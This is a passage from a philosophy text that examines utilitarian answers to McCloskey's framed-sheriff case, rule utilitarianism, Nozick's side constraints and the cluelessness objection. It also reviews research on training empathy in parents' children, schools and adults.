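Step 2 is the natural one to dispute. If patients knew that surgeons did such things, they would stop going for check-ups. If people learned of the sheriff's fraud, they would stop trusting the courts. J. J. C. Smart, the Australian utilitarian who co-wrote *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973) with Bernard Williams, thought the loss of respect for law could be far worse than hundreds of painful deaths. Mill's theory of justice explains why the harm might be so great.

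### Mill on what a right is

In the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill separates duties of justice from other moral duties by whether a particular person can demand that we fulfil them. A rich man who never gives to charity may be failing in a duty, but no individual poor person can demand his money. If he doesn't pay his gardener, the gardener can demand his wages. Mill says that someone with such a claim has a right, meaning "a valid claim on society to protect him" in having something, whether by law or by education and public opinion. A tradesman has a right to compete fairly, but not to the £300 a year he happens to earn. Someone who owns £10,000 of stock paying 3 per cent does have a right to £300 a year, because society has undertaken to provide it.

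Mill's only reason why society ought to protect rights is general utility, but he thinks the kind of utility involved is exceptionally important. People can do without most good things or find substitutes for them, but nobody can do without security. If a stronger person could rob us of everything at any moment, only the pleasure of the present moment would be worth having. Security also requires that people nearly always obey the rules against hurting one another, since otherwise everyone would have to treat everyone else as a probable enemy. Mill believes this is why we feel so much more strongly about rights than about ordinary advantages, and why rights seem absolute.

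Rights are not absolute in Mill's theory. He says it may be a duty to steal medicine to save a life, or to kidnap the only qualified doctor and force him to work. In such cases, he remarks, we say that what is usually just is not just here, so that we don't have to call an injustice praiseworthy. He also thinks our sense of justice gives conflicting answers. In a workers' co-operative, skilled members can claim higher pay because they contribute more, and unskilled members can reply that nobody should suffer for lacking talent. Mill finds that neither argument can be refuted on grounds of justice alone, and concludes that only social utility can decide between them.

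So the accused man has a right not to be framed because people are much safer when courts try to convict only the guilty. This explains well why the right matters so much in general, but Mill's example of the kidnapped doctor makes it hard to see why the right should stop the sheriff. The accused would lose his life, while the doctor loses only an afternoon. But framing the accused would save 200 people, and kidnapping the doctor saves one.

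### If nobody finds out

McCloskey anticipated the reply that the truth would come out, so he gave the sheriff excellent evidence that nobody would ever discover the fraud. Frey (1984) describes the general problem in *Utility and Rights*. If utilitarians explain why killing is wrong by its effects on other people, they have no objection when those effects are absent, and they may even have a reason to kill when the effects are good. They can still count the happiness the victim would have had, but Frey points out that this makes people replaceable, because another equally happy life would make up for the loss. In the surgeon's case, saving the five patients would more than make up for the loss of the young man.

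Mill might say that a secret framing still damages security, because people can be in danger without knowing it. But suppose the sheriff's town has 10,000 residents, all equally likely to be the scapegoat or one of the riot's 200 victims. Each resident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being executed if the sheriff is willing to frame someone, compared with a 200 in 10,000 chance of dying in the riot if the sheriff is honest. If security means a low risk of violent death, the dishonest sheriff provides more of it. People surely have a special need for security against their own officials, but if the reason is that corrupt officials usually do more damage than rioters, that reason doesn't apply here.

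A real sheriff could never be so sure of secrecy. The deputy who planted the evidence might talk, and the real culprit might confess. The mob would also learn that threatening a massacre brings a quick conviction, even if it believed the man was guilty. But if exposure would do ten times as much harm as the framing prevents, framing the man would still have the better expected result whenever the chance of exposure was below 1 in 10. In this reasoning, his innocence matters mainly because somebody might find out.

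### Would a better rule protect him?

A rule utilitarian rejects step 1 and asks which rule would do the most good if people generally accepted it. A rule against punishing the innocent seems far better than one that lets sheriffs frame people when they think it useful. The sheriff must therefore not frame the man, whatever the consequences.

David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that some versions of rule utilitarianism collapse into act utilitarianism, which judges single acts. In McCloskey's case, breaking the rule that nobody may punish the innocent does more good than keeping it, so we can improve the rule by adding an exception for cases exactly like that one. The new rule has all the good results of the old one and also saves the riot's victims. If we add an exception for every other case in which breaking the rule would do more good, the rule will require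 the best act every time, just as act utilitarianism does.

The argument works for rules as descriptions of ideal behaviour, but is weaker for rules that real people have to learn and apply. Suppose that over a century 500 sheriffs believe they are in McCloskey's situation and only two are right. If the rule allows framing, those two save a net 398 lives, 199 each, but the other 498 each kill an innocent man without saving anyone. Even ignoring the damage to trust, the rule without the exception saves 100 more lives, so that rule does not collapse.

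Smart also doubted Lyons's argument because of cases where the best choice depends on what other people choose. In an example he took from Richard Brandt, a Frenchman lives in wartime England, where the government asks people to keep their homes no warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. The Frenchman reasons that almost everybody else will obey, so heating his own house above the limit will do no harm. If everyone reasoned this way, the country would run short of fuel. An exception for harmless disobedience therefore improves the rule only if few people use it.

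Smart suggested that in a society of act utilitarians, each person should decide by something like a throw of dice, with a small probability p of disobeying. If n people disobey, each gains a in comfort and together they do damage f(n). The community's net benefit is then

na − f(n)

and the best p makes the expected value of this as large as possible. With 10,000 homes, a gain of 10 units for each warm home and damage of n²/100, the best p is about 1 in 20. About 500 homes are then warm, for a net benefit of roughly 2,500 units, whereas if nobody obeyed there would be a net loss of 900,000. Smart thought that in real cases p would be so small that people would simply obey. The accused man gets no help from this, however, because the sheriff is acting alone and not as one of thousands making the same choice.

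Even if the theory does not collapse, the protection it gives the accused depends on facts that have little to do with him. If three of the 500 sheriffs were right instead of two, the exception would save 597 lives and take 497, so the better rule would let the sheriff hang him. McCloskey (1965), in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, argues that rule utilitarianism does no better than act utilitarianism here, since unjust punishments can be useful as a general practice. For example, a government might prevent many bombings by imprisoning the parents of anyone who planted a bomb. Those who adopt the theory because they care about welfare also need to explain why they should still follow the rule in the rare case where everyone can see that doing so will lead to 199 more deaths.

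### Hare's two levels

Hare tried to explain how framing the man could seem so clearly wrong to decent people even though utilitarianism is true. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. In critical thinking, we weigh everyone's preferences as his trumpeter weighed the neighbour's against his own. Only a being with complete knowledge and no bias, whom Hare called an archangel, could do this perfectly. In intuitive thinking, we follow fairly simple principles that we learned when young and feel bad about breaking. Hare wanted people to live mostly by intuitive thinking and to use critical thinking to choose their principles and settle conflicts between them.

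Hare places rights at the intuitive level. In a reply to J. L. Mackie in Frey's collection, he gives the example of Tom, who is consumed with desire for Ann. She would slightly prefer to refuse him for now. If we compare only the strength of their preferences, Tom should get his way. But someone equally concerned for everybody would choose a principle that lets people decide what happens to their own bodies, because its general acceptance serves people's interests best. Under that principle, Ann may refuse Tom even though his preference is much stronger. By the same reasoning, we should bring up future sheriffs to find it almost unthinkable to frame anyone. The collapse argument does not undermine Hare's view, because at the critical level he already judges single acts by their consequences.

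Thomas Nagel reviewed Hare's book *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books and accepted much of this. He thought the theory very unlikely to justify obvious atrocities in practice, and he agreed that an overwhelming revulsion against torture is better than a readiness to consider it case by case. But he doubted that Hare had correctly explained why such acts are wrong. For Hare, the ultimate reason not to betray a friend is that it is useful for people to have a fairly inflexible disposition against betrayal, whereas Nagel thought the friendship itself provides a reason. The same objection applies to the case of the surgeon, since it would be strange to tell the young man's mother that the surgeon's fault was lacking a generally useful inhibition.

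McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects that everyday principles conflict much more often than Hare supposes, so people would have to think critically very often. The sheriff faces such a conflict between his duty to protect the town and his duty to be fair to suspects. According to Hare, he should settle it by critical thinking, and if he does this correctly, he will frame the man. Hare could reply that a frightened official facing a mob should not trust his own calculations. This is excellent advice for real sheriffs because they are likely to be mistaken, but that reason does not apply to McCloskey's sheriff.

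### Accepting the verdict

Smart rejected step 4 and accepted that McCloskey's sheriff ought to frame the man. McCloskey had written that Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian he knew of who was happy with this answer. Smart replied that he was not happy about it and hoped the case would never arise. But he found the opposite answer hard to accept too, because it means letting hundreds of people die painfully. He added that a utilitarian might sensibly prefer to live among people who could not bring themselves to do what the sheriff should do, because a man tough enough to hang an innocent person for the public good would be dangerous if tempted to do it for his own.

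Smart gave an example in which secrecy seems to help the utilitarian's case. A man dying on a desert island makes his companion promise to give his gold to the South Australian Jockey Club. Nobody else knows of the promise, and after his rescue the companion gives the gold to a hospital that badly needs an X-ray machine. Smart thought that only someone heartless could object. He may be right, but the promise was made to a man who is now dead, whereas the victims of the sheriff and the surgeon would lose their lives.

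Smart was inclined to think that we should test our reactions to particular cases by general principles, since those reactions may only reflect our upbringing. He admitted that the same might be true of our approval of benevolence, and that he was sometimes drawn to the opposite method. This weakens his defence considerably, because if upbringing might explain both the principle and our horror at the framing, it gives us no reason to keep the principle and dismiss the horror.

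Utilitarians do better when they ask their critics to explain why the numbers matter in some cases but not in others. Foot compared her judge with the driver of a runaway tram who can steer away from five workmen towards one. Most people think the driver should turn, although he too will kill one person to save five. Foot's explanation was that positive duties to help people are generally weaker than negative duties not to injure them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge can avoid injuring anyone, but only by failing to help the hostages, and the surgeon faces a similar choice.

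Thomson found a case that does not fit Foot's explanation. A passer-by sees the runaway trolley and can throw a switch to divert it, which would kill one person. If she does nothing, she merely fails to save the five. Foot's explanation implies that she should leave the switch alone, but Thomson thinks that she may throw it. Garrett, in *Trolleys, Transplants and Other Dangerous Things*, argues that no morally relevant difference explains why we judge the trolley and transplant cases so differently, and that we should resolve the tension in the utilitarian's favour.

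Another possible difference Thomson considers is whether the agent needs the victim. The passer-by could still save the five if the lone workman vanished, but the surgeon could not save his patients without the young man. The sheriff needs his scapegoat in the same way. However, Thomson imagines a case where the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley would still hit them if the lone workman's body did not stop it. She thinks the passer-by may turn the trolley even though the rescue now depends on the workman. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants one formula to cover every case. It is much weaker evidence that the surgeon may operate, since people can often be sure of a judgement before they can state the principle behind it.

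### Rights as limits, not goals

We could not protect the accused man by treating violations of rights as bad in themselves and trying to have as few of them as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* calls this approach a "utilitarianism of rights" and traces it to Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Framing the man would violate one person's rights but stop the rioters from violating the rights of 200 people by murdering them, so someone who wanted as few violations as possible would frame him.

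Nozick regarded rights as side constraints, limits on what anyone may do in pursuing any goal, including protecting rights. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) describes his discussion of a case like the sheriff's, in which someone wrongs an innocent person to stop a mob from wronging many others. Nozick thought that anyone who defends this as respecting rights has misunderstood them. In his view, the sheriff must not violate the man's rights, even if rioters will then violate everyone else's.

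A side constraint also requires more than keeping one's own wrongdoing to a minimum. Thomson imagines that the surgeon's patients need organs because he poisoned them himself, hoping to inherit their money, and now regrets it. If he lets them die, he will have murdered five people, and if he cuts up the young man, he will have killed only one. Thomson still thinks he must not operate.

| Case | To have the fewest rights violated | To kill the fewest people oneself | Under a side constraint |
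|---|---|---|---|
| Sheriff facing the riot | Frame the man | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Surgeon whose patients are ill by chance | Leave the young man alone | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Surgeon who poisoned his patients | Operate | Operate | Leave him alone |

Side constraints fit most people's judgements about all three cases, but if violating someone's rights is so terrible, it seems odd to forbid an act that would prevent 199 such violations on balance. Nozick answers that each person is an end and not a tool for other people's purposes, so nobody may sacrifice one person for others without that person's consent. Foot mentions a further advantage of refusing to make such sacrifices. If we always had to choose the lesser harm, a murderer known to keep his promises could make it our duty to kill an innocent person by threatening to kill two.

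The harder question is whether a constraint holds whatever the consequences. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely" in the chapter where he discusses the moral basis of rights. People are not merely resources for others, which is a reason to give their rights great weight, but it doesn't follow that no disaster could outweigh them. Nozick himself left open whether a constraint might give way to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who would override it to prevent, say, a million deaths has to explain why 900,000 are not enough. As Hare pointed out to Mackie, anyone who thinks that rights can sometimes give way needs a method for deciding when. Hare and Mill both had a method, but it was the same one that put the accused man in danger.

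### What the sheriff feels

If the sheriff relied on empathy instead of a theory of rights, his decision could depend on whom he saw last. Suppose he visits the man he is about to hang, who is writing to his daughter and asks whether the judge has seen the train ticket that proves he was elsewhere. If the sheriff shares the man's fear, he may find it impossible to go on with the hanging. But suppose he then walks home through the part of town that the mob has threatened and sees a woman pushing a wardrobe against her door while her children watch. If he shares her fear too, he may feel that it would be cruel to let her family die for the sake of his own scruples.

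The rioters may also be full of empathy. They are angry about a crime, and some of them probably knew the victim. Mill thought that the desire to punish grows out of two natural feelings, self-defence and sympathy for those who have been harmed. He held that it "has nothing moral in it" until people subordinate it to the good of society. Sympathy for a murdered girl does not help the crowd identify her killer, and it may make them less patient with anyone who wants to investigate.

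If the sheriff's empathy is partial, the man's fate depends on whom the sheriff happens to feel for. Increasing that empathy until he felt equally for everyone would not protect the man either. Hare's critical thinking already requires the sheriff to put himself in the position of each person affected. If he does this perfectly, he will understand one man's wish to live and 200 other wishes that are just as strong. If he then gives them equal weight, he will frame the man because the 200 wishes outweigh the one, which is the same conclusion that utilitarianism reaches.

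A defender of empathy could reply that psychologists studying such dilemmas have found that people recoil more from killing someone than from letting others die. This could make the sheriff hesitate to hang the man with his own hands. But he need only sign a paper and let someone else do the hanging, which is much less upsetting. The man's claim not to be hanged for something he didn't do is equally strong either way. It would be just as strong if he were a rude, dishonest drifter whom nobody in town could bear, and such a man is the most likely scapegoat. The surgeon's young man felt sympathy for the five patients and said so, but he was still entitled to refuse.

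## Judging acts by consequences no one can foresee

The sheriff and the surgeon know what will happen if they refuse to kill because their cases stipulate it, but real people have to guess, often in a hurry. In *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill answers the complaint that nobody has time before acting to work out an act's effects on the general happiness. He replies that one might as well say Christianity cannot guide anyone because there is no time to read through the Old and New Testaments before each decision. Mankind has had its whole past to learn what acts tend to do, he argues, so a man tempted to steal does not first have to investigate whether theft makes people unhappy.

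Mill compares this inherited knowledge to the Nautical Almanac, a book of tables showing where the sun, moon and stars will be. Navigation depends on astronomy, but sailors take the almanac to sea "ready calculated" instead of working out the positions themselves. Mill's secondary principles, such as keeping promises, similarly let people decide what to do without working out the consequences of every act.

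This reply relies on the difference between a standard of right and a method of deciding. In the almanac analogy, astronomy makes an entry correct, and the sailor only has to look it up. Hare later drew a version of this distinction with his two levels of moral thinking.

But sailors soon discover an error in their navigation tables, because it puts them in the wrong place. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) suggests that we can trust our rough judgement of consequences when we understand well how they come about and have often been right in similar situations. Sailors meet both conditions, and so do people who keep promises, if we consider only the next few years. Mill's standard, however, counts consequences no matter how distant they are, and nobody has checked the effects of keeping promises over centuries.

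### Actual and expected value

An act's actual value is the value of everything that happens as a result of it. We calculate its expected value in the same way as expected happiness. If an act A has n possible outcomes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and values V₁ to Vₙ, then

EV(A) = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + ... + pₙVₙ

The health officer can count value in lives saved. Ana's operation then has an expected value of 1. For the vaccine, we multiply each possible number of lives saved by its probability:

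EV(vaccine) = 0.007 × 0 + 0.034 × 1 + 0.084 × 2 + 0.140 × 3 + ... = 5

The vaccine is the right choice by expected value, whatever happens later, but it is the wrong choice by actual value if it saves nobody.

Actual value is also of little use to someone who has to decide. In a case modelled on one by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a salesman offers the officer two new drugs. One would save twenty children and the other would kill twenty, and no one can tell which is which. Buying the good drug would have the best actual results of all her options, so by actual value she does wrong if she buys the vaccine. But each drug has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 0, and she would be reckless to buy either. Mason makes a related point about someone who can save a life only by beating the chess champion Karpov. He can physically make the winning moves, but he doesn't know which they are,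 and this limits what a moral theory can sensibly require of him.

Mill did not directly discuss whether to judge acts by their expected or actual value, but one of his footnotes is relevant. A clergyman had asked whether a tyrant does right if he pulls his enemy out of the sea in order to torture him. Mill answered that this is a different act from an ordinary rescue, because the morality of an act depends entirely on the intention, "what the agent wills to do". If so, a disaster that nobody could have foreseen presumably can't make a rescue wrong, which fits expected value better than actual value.

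### Lenman's argument

More time to calculate would not help with a deeper objection, which James Lenman raised in 2000. His target was consequentialism, the family of views, including utilitarianism, that judge acts only by their consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Many important acts, such as killing or saving someone, affect who will exist later, and many trivial acts help to bring such acts about.
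2. The effects of these acts spread so widely that the foreseeable ones are a tiny part of the total.
3. So if the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether we are acting rightly.
4. In particular, we can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust.
5. But we can tell that he did, so consequentialism is false.

*The Cluelessness Objection* illustrates the second step with a doctor who, centuries ago, saved a pregnant woman who turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Small acts can have effects just as large. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so they conceive a different child. Everything that child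 and its descendants do is then partly a result of helping the old lady.

Some utilitarians have hoped that such effects fade. Smart compared them to ripples on a pond, and the philosopher G. E. Moore had tentatively suggested something similar in 1903. But the number of people whose existence depends on the stop grows with each generation. Others have hoped that the good and bad effects will cancel out. Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to show that they probably won't. Suppose that helping the old lady is worth 1 unit and has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit. The later effects partly cancel, but their sum is on average about 80 units from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. Helping her therefore has only about a 50.4 per cent chance of turning out better overall.

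### When the unknown effects balance

Lenman is therefore right about actual value, but expected value gives a clear answer in the same case. Each of the 10,000 later effects contributes 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, so helping the old lady still has an expected value of 1. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness. Helping her might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but it is equally plausible that walking past would. The Holocaust is also no longer a difficulty, since its foreseeable result was millions of murders.

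Lenman objects that this relies on the Principle of Indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can contradict itself. If someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, the probability that it is red is one half if we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one tenth if we list ten colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false but thinks a restricted one must be true, although nobody yet knows how to state it. Without one, we could not object to someone who was 90 per cent sure, for no reason at all, that helping the old lady would produce the dictator. Statisticians also often start from a similar assumption when they analyse a medical trial. A restricted principle seems enough for the case of the old lady, because the two dictator stories match in every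 detail except which act comes first.

Lenman also objects that if we recommend expected value, or a set of rules, because using it actually leads to the best results, we need to know that it does, and we don't. This objection applies to Mill's almanac too. A utilitarian can answer that expected value is itself the standard of right, not merely a way of meeting some other standard. The drawback is that acts that lead to catastrophe can then be right, but most people already accept this in the case of the doctor and the pregnant woman.

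### When the evidence points both ways

In complex cluelessness, we have some reason to think that the unforeseen effects of one act will be much better than those of another, some reason to think they will be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators have ranked it highly for the deaths it prevents among children under five. But saving children also affects population size, because the survivors have children and because parents may have fewer children when fewer die. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would make everyone else's life worse and that it would make it better. The political scientist Emily Clough raised a different worry, that governments may provide less health care when foreign donors pay for it. Unlike the two dictator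 stories, these arguments are not symmetrical.

The officer's vaccine raises the same problem. Suppose that a child who survives gains 60 years of good life, and that the child's effect on everyone else is worth either 40 years more or 100 years less. If p is the probability that the effect is harmful, each survivor adds

v = 60 + 40(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 140p

This is positive only if p is below about 0.71. If the experts' arguments support any p from 0.4 to 0.8, v could be anywhere from −12 to 44. Adding a third bid for the money, new curtains for the waiting room worth 1, helps show how this range affects the officer's choice.

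| Option | Expected value if p = 0.4 | Expected value if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine (5v) | 220 | −60 |
| Ana's operation (v) | 44 | −12 |
| Curtains | 1 | 1 |

An officer who settled on 0.8 would have to buy the curtains. This conclusion is repellent. Greaves admits that the worry about population sounds callous, and says only that we can neither rule out the harmful possibility nor be confident of it.

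The boundary between simple and complex cluelessness is blurry. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails altogether and that the problem is worse than she believes. Even helping the old lady might inspire onlookers to be kind, or might teach her to step into traffic and trust strangers to look out for her. Greaves points out that people face conflicting evidence when they choose a degree course or a job, or decide whether to give up caffeine, and most cope without much distress. But people who cope can still be wrong, and a wrong guess about caffeine does less harm than a wrong guess about a nation's children.

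### Probabilities without a single number

One response is to pick the most reasonable value of p. If the officer chooses 0.6, v is 16 and she should buy the vaccine. But she has no reason to choose 0.6 instead of 0.75, which would make v negative. Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* quotes an opponent, the philosopher James Joyce, who thinks we should have a range of probabilities rather than a single one when evidence is this ambiguous. Elga disagrees because someone with a range might turn down a bet that pays £15 if it rains and costs £10 if it doesn't, and then turn down the reverse bet, although taking both guarantees a profit of £5.

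A range of probabilities also requires a new rule for choosing, and Greaves compares three. The most liberal allows any option unless one other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range, so the officer may make any of the three purchases. The most restrictive forbids any option that another beats anywhere in the range, so it forbids all three. On the third rule, an option is definitely wrong if some other option beats it at every probability, even if it isn't always the same one. This rules out Ana's operation, because the vaccine is better when v is positive and the curtains are better when it isn't. Whether the officer may buy the vaccine is indeterminate, and Greaves thinks this best captures why people feel so uneasy about such choices. *Maximal cluelessness* defends the plausibility of the liberal rule, also called the maximality rule, and argues that it undermines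 many of the rankings of causes proposed by effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time.

DiGiovanni goes further, arguing that impartial concern for everyone's welfare never justifies preferring one act to another. He holds that to prefer an act on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that a perfected version of ourselves, able to add up every possible consequence, would give it the higher expected value. We have no such reason if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough. He thinks it is that coarse, partly because there are important possibilities nobody has thought of.

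This would bring back the problem for the old lady, so DiGiovanni has to deny that unknown considerations cancel out in expectation. He does so partly because discovering a new consideration would break the symmetry. A commenter on *Cluelessness* replied that we should then simply update our estimates. The commenter has a point, because a coin also breaks the symmetry when it lands, and one half was still the right probability beforehand. DiGiovanni's stronger argument is that not knowing which way the unknown effects point doesn't prove that they balance exactly.

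In August 2026 an online forum for effective altruists held a competition for the best criticisms of this argument and received 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the judges gave first prize to Elliott Thornley but kept back a larger prize of up to $50,000, because no essay had significantly changed their minds. (DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so this is weak evidence that the criticisms fail.)

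Thornley argues that even a clueless person can sometimes rule options out. The officer could draw lots, with a 1 in 5 chance of buying the vaccine and a 4 in 5 chance of the curtains. The expected value is ⅕ × 5v + ⅘ × 1 = v + 0.8, which beats Ana's operation whatever v is. But this doesn't rule out the vaccine or the curtains. Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, objected that an option can be the best at one probability and terrible at another, as the vaccine is here.

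Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, proposed degrees of preference instead of a yes or no. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of half their widths. The vaccine's range runs from −60 to 220, so its midpoint is 80 and half its width is 140. Its advantage over the curtains is (80 − 1)/140, or about 0.56. Clifton doubted that anyone could say where such ranges end, and the officer's case supports him, because raising the highest reasonable value of p from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the advantage to about 0.25.

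### Setting distant effects aside

Smart and the philosopher Shelly Kagan thought we could ignore distant consequences. Expected value justifies this for the old lady but not for the vaccine, because there is evidence about the vaccine's later effects. The MIT notes discuss a narrower definition of a consequence, in which the chain of effects ends when someone else makes a voluntary choice. The officer would then not be responsible for what the survivors' children do. But this definition doesn't fit the reasons people have for helping. A famine caused by a corrupt government gives us as much reason to send food as one caused by drought.

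In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) offer a more principled way to leave effects out. In bottom-up bracketing, we set aside each person for whom we can't say which option is better and add up the effects on the rest. In the officer's case, this is meant to leave Ana and the 50,000 children, so the officer buys the vaccine. In top-down bracketing, we look for the largest groups of people for whom, taken together, one option is clearly better.

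The two methods can disagree. Suppose a new flood barrier would give Farida 10 units of welfare if the next storm comes from the west, but she would lose 4 if it comes from the east. Gus would lose 4 if it comes from the west and gain 10 if it comes from the east. A ferryman would lose 1 unit in either case, and nobody can say how likely either storm is. Bottom-up bracketing sets Farida and Gus aside and rejects the barrier because it harms the ferryman. Top-down bracketing considers all three people together and accepts the barrier, because whichever storm comes, it produces 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 units more welfare than doing nothing.

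*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that shared second prize in the competition, defends the first method by arguing that reasons to help come from particular people. On this view, only the ferryman has a definite complaint. But Farida and Gus also have interests at stake, and they could reasonably say that uncertainty about which of them will benefit is no reason to ignore both.

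Both methods can also rank options in a circle, although Kollin and colleagues argue that a natural extension to a series of choices prevents anyone from exploiting this. DiGiovanni, a co-author, doubts that the most defensible versions will guide anyone in practice. Bednets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so we can't leave all of those people out of the assessment, and we still can't say how the gains and losses compare.

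### Does every moral theory have this problem?

Greaves argues that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so cluelessness threatens them all. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, also thinks other theories soon face the same difficulties. These difficulties do affect any duty to help people. But someone who believes in rights doesn't need to know the distant future to tell the sheriff not to hang an innocent man, and DiGiovanni agrees that rules against dishonesty still apply if we are clueless about total consequences. An act utilitarian has only consequences as a guide, and Mill's secondary principles can't provide another, because he justifies them by their consequences too.

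Utilitarians can say that their theory might be true even if nobody can follow it. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares this position to belief in an external world. If such a world can exist despite sceptical doubts about what we can know, consequences can determine what is right despite our ignorance of them. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman that shares his title, similarly argues that we have to settle what matters before we ask whether we can keep track of it.

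In a 2026 article in *The Journal of Ethics*, Slater suggests that consequentialists could accept widespread ignorance. They could also point to "closed scenarios", cases whose description rules out endless further effects. For example, if two people on a spaceship falling into a star have an hour to live, one can ease the other's pain without changing who is born later. Slater doubts that many people will find either reply satisfying. The comparison with scepticism does defend the claim that utilitarianism is true, but people want a moral theory to help them choose, and they rarely face closed scenarios.

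### Attention to what is near

Empathy does not avoid this problem. A person who feels for the old lady helps her without thinking about the distant future, but that does not show that distant effects are unimportant. The doctor who saved Hitler's ancestor may have felt deeply for the frightened woman in front of him, but his feelings did not change what followed. Caring about fewer people does not make the future easier to predict either. Greaves notes that someone who cares only about his own family faces a problem of the same structure. A father deciding whether to move his children to another city has good arguments on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them.

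Empathy and bracketing also leave out different people. Bracketing sets people aside when there is too little evidence about them. The officer's empathy leaves out most of the 50,000 children even though she knows quite well what the vaccine would do for them, and so ignorance of the distant future doesn't justify ignoring them.

DiGiovanni allows that virtues such as compassion can guide us even when we are clueless about total consequences. A nurse can comfort a patient because he is in pain, without predicting the long-term effects. But a government cannot use this defence if it wants to make a million people more compassionate because it expects society to benefit. The evidence for that forecast could easily support opposite conclusions. Citizens might give more to strangers, or they might feel more strongly for their own side in a conflict and hate the other side more. They might also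 choose different careers and marry different people, so the policy would change who is born.

Researchers can measure some results of empathy programmes, including unintended ones, but only for as long as they continue their studies. A mistake would also be harder to correct than an error in a nautical almanac. Sailors can check an almanac against the sky, but people whose feelings a government had altered would have to judge the results partly by those same feelings.

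## Methods of producing empathy and their measured effects

Comte planned in detail how to train altruism, but he never tested the plan. Parents, schools, prisons, hospitals and laboratories have since tried to produce empathy or concern in other people, and researchers have measured some of the effects on what people feel, what they judge to be right, or what they do. A change in one doesn't guarantee a change in the others. A questionnaire about feelings is also much cheaper than following people for ten years to see whether they hurt anyone.

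### Showing a child the harm

The American psychologist Martin Hoffman used the word "induction" for discipline in which a parent points out how a child's behaviour has affected someone else. For example, when a boy pushes his sister off a swing, his father might tell him that she is crying because he pushed her and she landed on her elbow. Hoffman thought that the boy then feels some of her distress and, knowing that he caused it, feels guilty. He thought that after many such episodes, the guilt comes to mind when the boy is only tempted to push someone, even if no adult is there.

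Hoffman believed this takes moderate pressure. The boy ignores his father if the pressure is too weak, but if it is too strong, he is so frightened or angry that he thinks about himself instead of his sister's elbow.

In 1967 Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein compared seventh-grade children whose parents disciplined them in different ways. Among middle-class children, those whose mothers often used induction tended to show more guilt when they completed stories about wrongdoing, and their classmates were more likely to call them considerate. Children whose mothers relied on force and threats tended to do worse. This pattern was largely absent among working-class children. In 1996 Julia Krevans and John Gibbs found that children whose parents used more induction were more empathic, and that more empathic children were more helpful, as Hoffman's theory predicts.

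These researchers observed families without assigning parents to a method. A parent may explain more to a child who already responds to explanations, and may shout at one who doesn't. Parents and children also share genes. Induction could therefore be correlated with empathy without producing it.

### A baby in the classroom

Researchers can test empathy programmes more fairly in schools, because they can choose at random which schools receive one. In Roots of Empathy, which the Canadian educator Mary Gordon started in 1996, a parent brings a baby to the same class about once a month for a school year. An instructor helps the pupils work out what the baby is feeling and gives related lessons between visits. Pupils have to attend, as they do other lessons, but nobody punishes them for being uninterested in the baby.

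In 2018, Paul Connolly and colleagues published a randomised trial of a school empathy programme, covering 1,278 pupils aged eight and nine in 74 primary schools in Northern Ireland. At the end of the programme, teachers rated the pupils who had taken part as slightly kinder and more helpful than the others. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Three years later the researchers found no lasting effect. They also found little sign that the programme had improved pupils' understanding of emotions, which was how it was supposed to work. An earlier randomised trial in Manitoba had reported longer-lasting reductions in aggression.

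The teachers who gave the ratings knew whether their class had had a baby in it, so some may have seen the improvement they hoped for. Random assignment also tests the programme only as a whole, so we can't tell whether the children became kinder because they felt more empathy or because a monthly visit from a baby made the classroom calmer.

### Courses for adults

Most empathy courses for adults either teach skills, such as recognising emotions in faces, or encourage people to think more about what others are going through. Zaki's *Empathy Is a Moral Force* describes this approach as effective overall, relying on a 2016 meta-analysis in which Emily Teding van Berkhout and John Malouff pooled 18 randomised trials with 1,018 participants. On average, people who took a course scored 0.63 of a standard deviation higher on tests of empathy than people who didn't. The figure was 0.51 after the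 researchers allowed for unpublished failures.

That effect is respectable, but it was larger for health professionals and university students than for other people, when researchers paid the participants, and on tests that measured only cognitive empathy. There is therefore much stronger evidence for teaching willing people to understand others than for making reluctant people care. A higher test score also does not show that a nurse treats her patients better.

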